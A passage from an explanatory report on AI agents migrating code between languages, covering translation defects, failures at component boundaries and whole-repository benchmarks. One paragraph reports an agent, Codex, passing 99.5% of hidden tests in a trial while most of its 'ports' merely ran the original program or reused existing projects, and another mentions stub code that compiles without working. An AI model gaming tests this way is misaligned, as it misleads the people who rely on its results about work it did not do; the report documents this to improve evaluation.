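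Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations by the eleven systems, and 93 of them caused wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those 86, the released version of the check never compared the C and Rust code on an input that would have revealed the problem. The true number of defects is probably higher, because Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs planted to measure how well the tests worked, depending on the system.

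Newer models do much better on small functions. Hassnain found defects in 48 of the 305 translations tested from VERT, one of the eleven systems, which dates from 2024. Kim and colleagues had gpt-6-sol, a 2026 model, translate the 519 C programs in VERT's benchmark, which average 13 lines, and found only the three errors described above. The two studies used different methods, and Kim and colleagues left some cases undecided, but these differences do not easily explain such a large gap. The results for `ANINT` show that a model with a low average error rate can still get a particular construct wrong most of the time.

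### Telling the model what the code means

Wang and colleagues built Multisage, a system that adds information to the prompt about what the code's operations do, which a model might otherwise overlook. It analyses the code's structure, types and calls to outside libraries. A specially trained model then writes a summary of the code, a description of each library function and some test cases. To check these notes, Multisage rewrites the program in several equivalent ways and generates notes for each version. If too few of the original notes recur, it keeps only the notes that most versions support.

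Multisage was tested on 164 short C++ exercises, which the models had to translate into Java. The table gives the share of translations that passed all their tests.

| Model | Code only | With all the notes | Without library descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.88% | 95.73% | 79.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-33B | 80.49% | 84.15% | 67.07% |
| Qwen-Plus | 69.51% | 90.24% | 70.73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.68% | 82.32% | 60.37% |
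| StarCoder2-15B | 46.95% | 71.34% | 48.78% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 14.02% | 31.10% | 6.10% |

The library descriptions mattered most. Without them, DeepSeek-V3 did no better than with the code alone, and three of the other models did worse. This fits the earlier example of the ID check, where a correct translation depended on the fact that the C++ function matches the whole string. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step helped much less, raising its score to 81.71%. All these models are now old, and newer ones probably need fewer descriptions of common libraries.

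Dai and colleagues argue that notes are not enough for a long migration, because a model can follow a correction in one file and overlook it in the next. In their system, ForTress, a model writes each translation rule as a small program, and ordinary software applies it wherever the same construct appears. Each rule includes the conditions under which it is safe to use. The model then tries to prove the rule correct in Lean, a proof checker, or to find a counterexample. For the rule that turned `ANINT` into `np.round`, it found the counterexample 2.5, which `ANINT` rounds to 3 and `np.round` rounds to 2. The corrected rule drops the fraction, then moves one step away from zero if the fraction was at least a half.

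ForTress collected 193 rules while translating parts of 15 scientific programs, about 106,000 lines of Fortran. Its translations produced the same output as the original code, bit for bit, in all 17 benchmarks. Two of the programs read memory before setting it, though, so some of their tests matched only after both versions started with that memory set to zero. Opus 5.5, which translated the code directly and corrected itself using test results, matched the original in 13 benchmarks. ForTress also cost less in model usage ($960 against $1,721) because it could reuse its rules.

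The proofs cover only part of this result. Dai and colleagues kept 188 records on the rules, of which 121 contain a finished proof, and some of those proofs hold only under extra conditions. People also had to check that the Lean definitions matched the real languages, which took about one person-week. Like *IRONPROOF*, ForTress treats numbers as exact in its proofs, so it still relies on running both programs to detect differences in floating-point rounding.

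## What breaks where components meet

An agent can correctly translate the code on both sides of a component boundary and still break the system, because a replacement is safe only if it keeps everything the neighbouring components rely on. A boundary is any place where one part of a system passes data or control to another, such as a function call, a message between two services or a database table that two programs share. Failures there often can't be traced to a single wrong line, so a reviewer who knows both languages can't find them by comparing one line with its original, as they could with a mistranslated `ANINT`.

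### Why a boundary is harder than the code on either side

Often nobody has written down how two components should interact. Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, note that the interfaces between large cloud systems have few formal descriptions. In their example, the data-processing system Spark requests the size of a compressed file, gets −1, and runs an assertion on the size. Each side is reasonable on its own, since programmers commonly use −1 for "unknown" and a file can't have a negative size.

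The evidence needed to check a boundary between components is also scattered. An engineer can check a translated function against its original, but checking a boundary may require every caller, the message definitions, both programs' settings and some knowledge of what is already in the database. Different teams may own these, in different repositories.

Each component's tests can pass even when the components don't work together. Teams usually test a component against a stand-in they wrote for its neighbour. If they are wrong about how the neighbour behaves, the stand-in is wrong in the same way. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) instead tested how Spark exchanges data with Hive, another widely used data system, and found 15 new discrepancies between them.

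When a boundary between components fails, the error may appear elsewhere. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) describes an experiment with bugs deliberately planted in OpenStack, a cloud platform made up of many services. The effects spread to other services in 37.5% of the failures. An agent that starts from the error message may therefore try to repair a component that works.

### A half-migrated ID

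Suppose a shop widens its customer IDs to 64 bits in the service that issues them, but a warehouse service still reads each ID as a signed 32-bit integer and a web page still reads it as a JavaScript number.

The warehouse keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so any ID above 2,147,483,647 changes. An ID of 3,000,000,000 becomes 3,000,000,000 − 2^32, or −1,294,967,296. JavaScript's ordinary numbers are floating-point values with 53 bits of precision, so they can't represent every integer above 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992.

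| ID sent | Warehouse reads | Web page reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | −1,294,967,296 | 3,000,000,000 |
| 4,294,967,297 | 1 | 4,294,967,297 |
| 9,007,199,254,740,993 | 1 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |

The 1 is more dangerous than a negative ID, which at least looks wrong. The shop probably has a customer with ID 1, who will now receive someone else's order. Packt's *Disabling tags* uses the same number, 4,294,967,297, to illustrate Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data between programs. A program that still has the 32-bit definition decodes it as 1 and does not crash. The format is meant to work this way. According to mousemelon.dev's *Number types*, widening a field from 32 to 64 bits is safe for existing data, but old software has to drop the higher bits of any number too large for it.

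Every component here is correct according to its own types. The shop declares a 64-bit integer and sends one, the warehouse declares a 32-bit integer and gets one, and the web page gets a number. No compiler checks more than one of the three programs. The shop's tests can include very large IDs and still pass, since they never run the warehouse's code.

The team can detect the problem by sending IDs through the real chain and comparing what arrives with what was sent. An ID of ten billion, about the size Google told its model to use in tests, would expose the fault in the warehouse, where it would arrive as 1,410,065,408. JavaScript represents ten billion exactly, so exposing the fault in the web page takes an odd number above 2^53. To avoid both faults, the team can widen the ID type in every reader before any component issues a large ID, and send the ID to the web page as text.

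At Google, it was difficult to find all the code that read the IDs. Nikolov and Taneja explain that programs often declared the IDs as plain integers, so a search by type could not distinguish an ID from any other integer. In 2024 they said the next step for their toolkit was migrations across several components that exchange data.

### Signatures, formats and missing values

A compiler that sees both a function and its callers will report a mismatched signature. Between services, nothing reports the mismatch until a request fails. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many companies' language models. Its release *v1.101.0rc1* renames the field `api_key_id` to `target_id` in one set of results. A client that looks up the old name may stop with an error, or continue with a blank value if its author supplied a default. A contract test would catch this, because the client's team records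 the fields it needs and the service's team checks every new version against that record.

Formats can change while every name and type stays the same. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. After one of them, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints `3`. A person reading the output might work out what happened, but a script that searches it for "HIGH" will find nothing.

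Another change made Python's `sum` more accurate for floating-point numbers, so its results stopped matching totals that a program had already stored in a ledger. To find such differences, engineers have to compare the exact text or bytes that leave the component. They also have to run the new version on data that the old version saved, because tests that start with an empty database will miss the ledger problem.

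Missing values cause trouble because two components can use the same type for a field but interpret its absence differently. Before the LiteLLM release, a client could remove a user from every team by sending an update with an empty list of groups. Now an empty or missing list leaves the user's teams unchanged, while a non-empty list still replaces them all. A script that removes departing employees this way would send a valid request, but the employees would keep their access. A useful test sends each field missing, null, empty and filled, then checks what the service stored.

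### Error conventions

The same LiteLLM release also made the gateway reject requests to give access to a team that does not exist. It used to accept them and store the unknown team ID, but now it returns code 400, which marks the request as invalid. The new behaviour is more sensible, but it breaks scripts that set up access before creating the teams.

If the new component accepts input the old one rejected, the change is harder to notice, because no request fails and bad data accumulates until another program reads it. Callers also use the error to decide whether to try again. Suppose an old payment service reported a declined card as a permanent refusal, and its port reports every failure as temporary. Each caller will keep resubmitting a payment that can never succeed.

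Ordinary tests rarely cover how code handles failures in the components it calls, because those components work during the tests. Engineers have to make a component fail on purpose, with each kind of error and with no response, and compare how its callers behave before and after the migration.

### Memory that two components use

Bun's port produced a clear example of a dispute over who frees memory. Bun exchanges data with the programs it starts through pipes, and in this code a C library called libuv managed them. Sumner shows how the first Rust version closed one:

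1. The Rust code gives libuv the pipe's address and asks it to close the pipe.
2. libuv keeps the address and returns at once. It will finish the job on the next turn of its event loop, the cycle in which it handles waiting work.
3. The Rust variable that owns the pipe reaches the end of its block, so Rust frees the memory automatically.
4. On the next turn, libuv uses the memory that Rust has freed, then calls a function in Bun that frees it again.

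Either mistake in the last step can crash the program or corrupt unrelated data. Rust's compiler accepted this code because it can't detect that a C library keeps an address after a call returns. Step 3 has no counterpart in Zig.

A reviewing agent caught the double free before the merge. The fix was to wrap the pipe in `Box::leak`, which stops Rust from freeing it. Bun's function still frees the memory once libuv has finished, so nothing leaks.

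Tests can miss a bug like this because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a moment, so the program may appear to work. Bun's team runs its tests with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports any use of freed memory. It could have caught this bug, but only if a test closed a pipe in this way.

### Order, transactions and shared state

Sometimes every call between components is valid but the sequence of calls is wrong. ROS is a framework that connects the separate programs in a robot, and version 2 organises communication very differently from version 1. *ROSTrans* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 108 tasks that moved code from ROS 1 to ROS 2. One of the original programs requests a list of albums from a music service, then requests the titles on each album. A model's translation set up the connection correctly but made only one call, so it never used the list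 of albums to request the titles. The test detected the error because it checked the sequence of requests as well as the output.

The models failed all 300 attempts at tasks in which one program calls another's service. To check that the tasks were possible, one of the researchers solved two of them by hand, without seeing the reference solution.

A migration that moves the boundary between components can easily break a database transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose an old program reduces the stock and records the order in one transaction, and the new system handles stock in a separate service. If the system crashes between the two steps, the stock is reduced but no order exists. Both services work as designed, and a test in which nothing crashes will pass. Engineers can find the fault by stopping the system between the steps and inspecting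 the stored data. They also need to send overlapping requests, since two customers might now both buy the last item.

### Build and configuration

The 16,000 compiler errors in Bun's port appeared because Rust has stricter rules than Zig about how parts of a program may depend on each other. The Zig version was compiled as a single unit, so its files could refer to each other in circles. Zig's compiler also checks only the code a program uses, and Anthropic says this let the circular imports pass.

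Sumner split the Rust version into packages, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Rust does not allow two crates to depend on each other. If the CSS parser used a helper from the bundler, and the bundler used the CSS parser, the code would compile in Zig but not as two separate Rust crates. Sumner had tried to untangle the Zig code just before the port, but that was not enough.

Instead of starting again, he had agents decide for each circular dependency whether to delete it, move some code to another crate or redraw the boundary. These agents wrote down their decisions, and a second set carried them out. The 16,000 errors appeared only after that. Many probably had nothing to do with the circular dependencies, since the agents had translated the code without compiling it. The agents worked through the errors in 1,610 commits (saved changes), all made on 6 May.

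Failures like these are common and easy to notice, so they take time to fix but seldom reach users. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 74.3% of the attempts that did not build stopped at a missing header or message package. The models had mostly kept real ROS 1 packages that the new program should have dropped or replaced. The benchmark is somewhat harsh here because it did not let models edit the file that declares a program's packages, which an engineer would edit.

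Agents that could edit everything had similar trouble. When Claude Code moved large Java applications between frameworks, Pavuluri and colleagues attributed only 9% of its build failures to the code itself. The rest came from library versions, project layout and build plugins. The pattern depends on the agent, since code accounted for 52% of Codex's build failures. An application can also build successfully with configuration errors in it. In Jakarta EE, for example, Java code refers to entries in XML files by name, and the compiler doesn't check that the names match. Building and starting the application on a clean machine will expose most such errors.

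### Behaviour that lives outside the program

Old systems often rely on work that doesn't appear in their source code. A database trigger, a rule that runs whenever a record changes, may fill in the date of the last edit. A scheduler may start a billing program only after another program has finished its files. If a team ports the billing program and starts it at a fixed time instead, it will sometimes read an incomplete file, even if every line was translated correctly.

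Frameworks also determine some of an application's behaviour, such as the addresses of its pages. One framework serves pages at addresses ending in `.xhtml`, and Pavuluri and colleagues' tests require the migrated application to keep those addresses because users and other programs can see them. When Claude Code migrated the large applications, missing addresses accounted for 41% of failed tests, more than any other category.

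To catch these failures, a team has to run the whole system, including the database and scheduler, through a full business cycle such as the end of a month, and then compare the stored records and files. The old and new programs may give identical direct replies even when the data they store differs.

### Translating files in groups

If agents introduce errors where files meet because they translate one file at a time, translating connected files together should help. Chand, Pretschner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DepWareTrans* on pairs of languages that can run in the same program, mainly Java and Kotlin. A half-finished port between such languages can still compile and run, and the original Java tests keep working throughout, so nobody has to translate them.

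DepWareTrans draws a graph of which files depend on which, using imports, type references and similar clues. It groups files that depend on each other in a circle, then builds batches of up to 25 files, ordered so that everything a batch depends on is either inside it or already translated. It splits a group only when the group is too large for a batch.

The model receives the full source of a batch of files, along with the types and function signatures those files use from elsewhere. After each translation, the system compiles the entire repository, part Java and part Kotlin, and runs all the tests. It sends any errors back to the model and repeats the process until everything passes.

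The researchers started with STAR, a German company's time-tracking application with about 400 daily users and 51,020 lines of Java in 1,470 files. The team had tried to port it one file at a time and failed. The researchers added six open-source Java libraries and compared DepWareTrans with single-file translation, which allowed up to ten attempts per file. Both methods used GPT-5.3 Codex.

Single-file translation with feedback worked on four of the libraries, where at least 97% of files passed. Size alone does not explain why it failed badly on commons-text, because one of those four, commons-codec, is nearly as long, at 25,431 lines. The table shows the other two libraries and STAR. Each figure is the share of files or batches after which the whole repository compiled and passed its tests.

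| Repository | Single files with feedback | Batches without feedback | Batches with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| commons-csv | 58.33% | 66.66% | 91.67% |
| commons-text | 8.04% | 100% | 100% |
| STAR | 9.39% | 7.84% | 100% |

STAR needed both batches and feedback. After three rounds of repair, 49.02% of its batches had passed, and after eight rounds, 98.04% had. In commons-csv, a class of about 3,000 lines that many other parts of the code use never passed. On these three repositories, translation used 5.0 million tokens with batching and 16.9 million without it, but took about 22 hours either way. DepWareTrans also completed ports from Java to Scala and from C# to F#, and the Scala port succeeded with each of three models.

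The errors support the idea that boundaries were the problem. In STAR's single-file port, 97% of the recorded errors were "cannot find symbol", meaning the code referred to something the compiler could not locate. For commons-text, single-file translation by Codex succeeded on nine of 112 files in Scala and nine in Kotlin. A file's place in the repository, or the way the researchers set up the mixed build, seems to have mattered more than the quality of the translation.

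Batching gives the model more code to look at, and Chand and colleagues did not try batches of unrelated files, so their experiment does not show that dependencies are the best way to form the groups. STAR's tests are unusually thorough, covering 96% of its lines. A system with weaker tests could pass all of them with more of its boundaries broken.

### The cost of running two languages at once

Every port done in stages creates temporary boundaries between old and new code that neither the original system nor the finished one needs. Suppose a system has 300 links between components, and a team ports the components in random order. When a fraction f of them has moved, a link joins an old component to a new one with probability 2f(1 − f). About 54 links cross between the languages when a tenth of the components have moved, and about 150 when half have. Each of these links may need a temporary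 adapter to convert values, errors and ownership of memory.

Translating in dependency order reduces this work. Unless DepWareTrans has to break a dependency cycle, the translated Kotlin never depends on untranslated Java, so most adapters only have to handle calls from Java to Kotlin.

LiteLLM's gateway runs a mix of Python and Rust in production as it moves to Rust. Operators can turn on the Rust code for one model at a time. The Python code still receives each request, checks permissions and chooses where to send it. The Rust code translates the request into the provider's format and makes the network call. If the Rust code fails for any reason, the Python code handles the request instead.

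The fallback protects users, but it can also hide faults. The Rust code could fail on a third of requests while customers noticed only a slight delay. A test of the Rust code might pass because Python handled the request. If Rust fails after the provider has done the work, the customer could pay for it twice. LiteLLM adds a header to each response that came from Rust, so operators can count how often the new code is used, and tests can require the header.

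Some mixed states involve other companies. When Anthropic (2026) updated its programming libraries to use new response formats for files and skills, requests with the old headers still received the old formats, so customers could move when it suited them. Until Anthropic drops the old formats, it has to keep both versions working and test changes against both.

### Would more context solve the problem?

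For dependencies inside one repository, it is plausible that agents break boundaries because they see too little of the system, and that a larger context and better dependency analysis will fix this. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 can take in a million tokens at once by default. At ten tokens a line, STAR comes to about 510,000 tokens, so a model could read all of it and might not need batches. Larger codebases would still not fit. Bun's Zig code would come to about 5.4 million tokens, and Google's code runs to billions of lines.

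But agents with access to code don't always use it well. Pavuluri and colleagues' agents had the complete application and could build and run it, yet they almost never produced a fully equivalent program. The agent that found Bun's pipe bug had less context than the agent that wrote the code, but an instruction to assume that the code was wrong helped it find the bug.

Better dependency analysis can't find everything either, because some of the contract is not in the code. No import connects the shop to the warehouse's old copy of the message format, or the billing program to its scheduler. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026) adds that analysing the starting environment can't reveal errors that depend on library versions and appear only at run time. Its example is internal rules that changed between NumPy 1 and 2.

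Running the system supplies some of this missing information. When Zhao and colleagues fed build and test errors back to Claude Opus 4.6 for three rounds, its success rate on the same tasks rose from 11.1% to 49.1%.

Even then, a run reveals only the faults that its inputs trigger. Chen and colleagues used typical inputs to test every wrong repair that their tasks allowed, and 41.0% passed. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note for the change, cut this to 6.5%. The researchers wrote those inputs themselves, which could have made the method look more effective than it is, but a model that saw only the release note and the visible requirements did almost as well with three inputs (7.0%).

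The method was less effective on whole programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model tested. The model made few mistakes, but of its wrong programs that ran without an error, 71.3% passed the typical check and 48.1% still passed with the extra input.

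## What whole-repository benchmarks show

Many boundary failures appear only when a complete program runs, so researchers now test agents by having them port entire repositories. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks that every agent attempts under the same conditions. Its results depend heavily on the scoring method, because the same translation can do well under one method and fail completely under another.

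### Four ways to score a translation

Text similarity compares a translation with a reference version in the same language. CodeBLEU, a common measure, is the average of four scores: how well short runs of words and symbols match, how well the language's keywords match, how much of the syntax tree matches, and how similarly data flows between variables. Suppose the reference version adds up a Java array of length n:

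```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
```

A translation with `i <= n` matches 20 of the line's 21 words and symbols, but it crashes when it reads past the end of the array. Another translation uses `Arrays.stream(a).sum()` and gets the right total, but it shares almost none of the text.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that CodeBLEU scores reveal little about whether a translation is correct. UniTrans, a system built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, passed the tests on 94.36% of one set of tasks. StructCoder, a much smaller model, passed on only 19.25% of the tasks it could attempt, yet its CodeBLEU scores were close to those of UniTrans. Among systems based on large language models, correct translations scored on average only about 10 to 13 points higher than incorrect ones.

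Compilation shows that the code obeys the rules of its new language. A stub does that too, as the agents that ported Bun discovered.

Unit tests measure behaviour by calling individual functions and checking what they return. However, somebody has to port the tests along with the program, and they run only if the translated functions have the names and types used in the tests. May and colleagues avoided this problem because their upgrades stayed in Java, where the original tests still worked.

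Black-box tests run the finished program and check only its output, such as printed text, an exit code or the reply to a web request. The same test therefore works on a C program and its Go translation, however the translator organises the new code. But a failed test gives little information about where the fault is.

### From single methods to whole classes

In a study from August 2026, Fan and colleagues compared 11 systems on 968 tasks that each involved a single method (a function that belongs to a class). They also tested five of the systems on 94 whole classes, which combine data with the methods that use it. Of these five, UniTrans generates tests and uses the failures to repair its translations, ExeCoder is a model trained specifically for translation, and the other three are general-purpose models.

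| System | Methods correct (G-TransEval) | Methods correct (TransCoder-Uni) | Classes compiled | Classes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTrans | 94.36% | 91.66% | 89.39% | 24.82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.86% | 89.79% | 83.51% | 22.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.04% | 86.31% | 74.82% | 19.33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.23% | 90.09% | 72.15% | 18.82% |
| ExeCoder | 81.58% | 87.41% | 60.46% | 12.06% |

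Most of these models are old or small, so the drop in scores from methods to classes is more interesting than the scores themselves. The drop is too large to come only from independent mistakes in individual methods. If UniTrans had a 94.36% chance of translating each method correctly, independently of the others, a class would need 24 methods before its chance of being entirely correct fell to 25%, and few classes have that many.

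Fan and colleagues examined 150 failed classes, 30 from each system. Of these, 106 (70.67%) had static semantic errors, which break the language's rules about names and types. Eighty of those 106 (75.47%) had the wrong function signature, which makes signature violations 53.33% of all the sampled failures. Another 29 classes had faulty logic, 12 had syntax errors and three failed while running.

A translated function can have the wrong signature and still behave correctly. In one of the study's single-method examples, a JavaScript function joins two large numbers stored as lists of digits. The model's C# version took and returned arrays, but the tests expected C#'s `List<int>` type and could not call it. JavaScript does not declare such types, so the source code did not specify which one to use. In a real port, the compiler would report the mismatch as soon as the function was compiled with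 the code that calls it.

Signature violations probably explain much of the gap between compiling and passing. About 89% of UniTrans's classes compiled, so compilation failures can account for only about one in seven of its failures. Yet signature violations were the most common fault in its sample, so many of its classes must have compiled by themselves but not matched the signatures used in the tests.

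Scores were also lower for translation into C++, which requires declared types, than into Python, which does not. The best result from Java to C++ was 12.77%, while UniTrans reached 54.26% from C++ to Python. Even for single methods, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 99.25% right from C++ to Python and 76.33% from Python to C++, where it had to work out the types.

### RepoMod-Bench

Black-box tests avoid the problem of signatures. In *RepoMod-Bench*, Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used them to test ports of 21 open-source programs in eight languages, from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator. They converted the projects' own tests into 11,616 black-box tests, dropped any that depended on a program's internals, and checked that every original program passed all of its remaining tests.

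Each agent received the old source code, an empty folder and the commands for building and running the new program. The tests stayed hidden, so an agent could not adjust its code to fit them. It had up to four hours per program and no human help.

In results from February 2026, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 passed an average of 48.2% of the tests. OpenCode, an open-source agent, passed 43.0% with GPT-5.2 and 42.0% with Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's Codex passed 30.4% with GPT-5.2. Codex's code compiled for 20 of the 21 programs, and the other agents' code compiled for all of them. The 12.6-point gap between the two agents using GPT-5.2 suggests that the software around a model matters, but each agent tried each program only once, so a few unlucky runs could change the ranking.

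| Lines in the original | Programs | Average tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to just under 50,000 | 6 | 66.9% |
| About 50,000 or more | 12 | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues call this a scaling collapse. Because agents can open files as needed and do not have to hold the whole program in memory, they attribute the collapse to agents losing track of how thousands of connected files work together. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the agents stopped early. They averaged 16 to 39 minutes per program, depending on the agent, although they had four hours. They typically wrote 10 to 12 of the more than 52 commands in taskwarrior, a task manager.

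Four programs show other difficulties, with scores that vary widely between agents:

| Program | Port | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gitleaks | Go to Rust | 91.4% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 2.9% |
| hugo | Go to Rust | 29.7% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 46.0% |
| jq | C to Go | 47.9% | 4.7% | 50.9% | 4.0% |
| prettier | JavaScript to Rust | 8.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

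Gitleaks searches code for passwords and other secrets left in it by mistake. It describes them with regular expressions, patterns for matching text, and Go and Rust support slightly different patterns. The two agents using GPT-5.2 passed only one or two of the 35 tests. Li and colleagues describe the difference as a genuine barrier to translation, but both agents using Opus 4.5 got past it.

Hugo builds websites from templates written in Go's template language. No Rust library fully supports that language, so a complete Rust port has to include a new template engine. Codex wrote 1,059 lines of code to replace Hugo, which has 122,000 lines.

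Migrating jq, which extracts and rearranges data, is difficult because the tool includes its own programming language. Claude Code handled the common expressions but failed on the advanced ones. A Go version called gojq already exists, and models may have seen it in training, so even a score of about 50% could overstate their ability.

Prettier formats source code according to detailed rules for each language it supports. Codex's migrated version compiled but returned its input unchanged, and it passed none of the 539 tests.

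Hidden tests do not prevent every kind of cheating. In a trial by Li and colleagues with ten programs, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but only three of its translations were real ports. Five simply ran the original program, and two relied on existing libraries or projects. Claude Code attempted real ports of nine programs and scored lower. Li and colleagues then banned such shortcuts in the instructions, and report that they disappeared.

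### When one bug fails almost every test

Tokei counts the lines of code in a project. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 translated it into 3,241 lines of Go but introduced an off-by-one error in the counting. Nearly every test checks a line count, so this one error caused 189 of the 196 tests to fail, for a score of 3.6%. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 scored 99.5%.

If a share s of the tests depends on a faulty piece of code, the score cannot exceed 1 − s, however good the rest of the translation is. Nearly all tests depend on shared code such as start-up routines and output formatting, so s is close to 1 when that code is faulty. In the translation of charcoal-cli, a tool for working with Git, a syntax error in one line of Python stopped the whole program from loading. The translation counted as a successful build but scored 0.5%.

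The score is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains. Tokei scored 3.6% but needed only a small repair, while taskwarrior scored about 10% and lacked most of its commands.

Li and colleagues let Claude Code continue from its own earlier work for five sessions on the ten programs from their trial. Tokei's score rose from 7.6% to 96.4%, but taskwarrior's only rose from 19.9% to 21.1%. The average gain was 11 points across all ten programs, but about 2.4 points without tokei.

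Before discarding a failed port, an engineer should check how its failures are distributed. If 189 tests all fail because a number is one too high, the port is nearly finished.

### Results from newer models

Models have improved considerably since February. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), they port 30 command-line programs, each into four other languages, and ten COBOL systems into Java. Roughly 100 to 400 hidden black-box tests check each command-line port. A separate checker scores a submission zero if it runs the original program, copies reference material or contains the expected answers.

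The scores below are from 29 October 2026. The overall score gives all 40 original programs equal weight, so the COBOL score must be four times the overall score minus three times the command-line score.

| Model | Overall | Command-line programs | COBOL (calculated) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 69.8% | 69.9% | $46.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | 67.6% | 69.9% | $57.82 |
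| GPT-6 Astra | 67.74% | 67.5% | 68.5% | $44.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% | 63.5% | 70.0% | $6.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.25% | 40.1% | 68.7% | $30.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | 45.16% | 36.9% | 69.9% | $6.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.62% | 37.5% | 70.0% | $0.94 |

These figures cannot be compared with RepoMod-Bench's because the two benchmarks use different programs and tests. Within Vals AI's table, newer models clearly score higher. GPT 5.4 scored 34.98% overall, about half the score of GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Sonnet rose from 39.89% in version 4.6 to 69.83% in version 5.5. The better models also run for longer, with Sonnet 5.5 averaging three hours and 20 minutes per task.

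The choice of target language made almost no difference. Average scores across all 79 models ranged from 21.90% for Rust to 23.13% for Java, with Python and C++ in between. But in Fan and colleagues' class-level tests, C++ was far harder than Python. The two studies used different programs and models, but the contrast would make sense if much of the difficulty with C++ in the class-level tests came from matching the types in the unit tests.

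Models still rarely produce a port that passes every test. Vals AI's commentary, written when GPT-6 Astra led the table, reports that that model passed at least half the tests in 89 of the 120 command-line ports but did not pass all the tests in any of them. Claude Fable 5 had a lower average, 60.1% against 67.5%, but was the only model to complete any ports, passing every test in six. The number of complete ports may be more useful than the average score to a team that wants to switch off its old program.

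### COBOL, Fortran and other less common languages

Models' training data contains far less COBOL or Fortran than Python. On 19 October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced two tests of how well models handle such languages.

MultiLangBench asks a model to build a database engine from scratch, compatible with the widely used SQLite, in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4% of the tests (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). This is strong evidence that the model can write a large program in an unfamiliar language. It is weaker evidence about migration, because the model does not have to work out what an old program does. SQLite's behaviour is also exceptionally well documented, unlike that of most COBOL systems. The average could also include a very bad result in one language. A model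 that passed 92% of the tests in 19 languages and none in COBOL would still score 87.4%.

The second test is closer to the work banks need. OpenAI asks the model to move existing COBOL programs to another language without changing what they do.

By the calculation above, none of the 79 models in Vals AI's COBOL results scores more than about 70%, and many score almost exactly that. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at less than a dollar per task, does as well as models that cost nearly 50 times as much. The scores would look like this if most good models passed every test for seven of the ten systems and none for the other three. If so, those three may be too hard for every current model, or their tests may be faulty. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with a version that has revised test suites.

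### When the evaluation is at fault

In their May 2026 study, Rabbi and colleagues counted a failure as false if the unchanged translation passed after they corrected the test set-up. Besides the missing mathematics library and the unfair time limits for Python, they found compile commands that omitted libraries for encryption and for very large numbers.

The tests can also be wrong. EvalPlus, one of the benchmarks in the study, has its tests in Python, so a model had to translate them before they could check Java code. In about 5–10% of the 164 cases, the model introduced errors into the tests, some of which rejected correct translations. Telling the model which data types to use cut this share to under 1%. In Avatar, another benchmark, four cases had tests that were wrong from the start.

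Some cases are harder to classify. A model sometimes translated all the logic correctly but left out the line that starts the program, so the program printed nothing. A simple script can detect and fix this. Rabbi and colleagues list this error separately from faults in the evaluation, which seems right because a user who ran the program would also get no output.

They do not estimate the overall share of false failures, but the effect on scores has an upper limit. GPT-4o failed on about 600 of 6,164 translations, so even if every failure were false, its success rate would rise by only about ten percentage points. That is enough to change the ranking on a benchmark where most agents score above 90%. But adding ten points to the 15.3% success rate on large programs would not make it a good result, unless the tests for those programs have much worse problems.

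Whole-repository benchmarks guard against some of these errors. Li and colleagues require the original program to pass every test, which catches most faulty tests. Vals AI has each model submit a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for setting up the machine where its program will run. If a library is missing from that machine, the failure is genuine because the model left the library out.

Scores can be too high as well. Checks had accepted more than two thirds of the defective C-to-Rust translations that Hassnain found.

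### What the benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks are harder than real migrations in some ways. Bun's original code is about two and a half times as long as the largest program in RepoMod-Bench, yet its port passed every test. Bun's agents could see the tests, and they had an expert's guidance and a far larger budget. A benchmark score for an agent that works alone for half an hour does not predict how a project like Bun's will turn out.

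In other ways, the benchmarks are much easier. Li and colleagues chose programs that communicate through a command line or web requests, because black-box tests need such an interface. This excludes graphical applications and libraries that other programs load directly. Vals AI runs its tasks without a network connection. Its COBOL systems include batch jobs and stored data, but everything runs in one controlled environment, so no connected service belongs to another team or changes during the migration.

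Test data is also much cleaner than live data. A customer database may contain records from several earlier versions of a program, including some that the current version would reject. The person who wrote a test file may never have seen such a record. Even if 400 hidden tests were a random sample of real use, passing all of them would only show, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

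RepoMod-Bench also does not account for users whom nobody has documented. Its tests come from the projects themselves, so they cover only the behaviour that the developers thought worth checking. By Hyrum's law, users will depend on much more than that.

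## Checking that old and new agree before release

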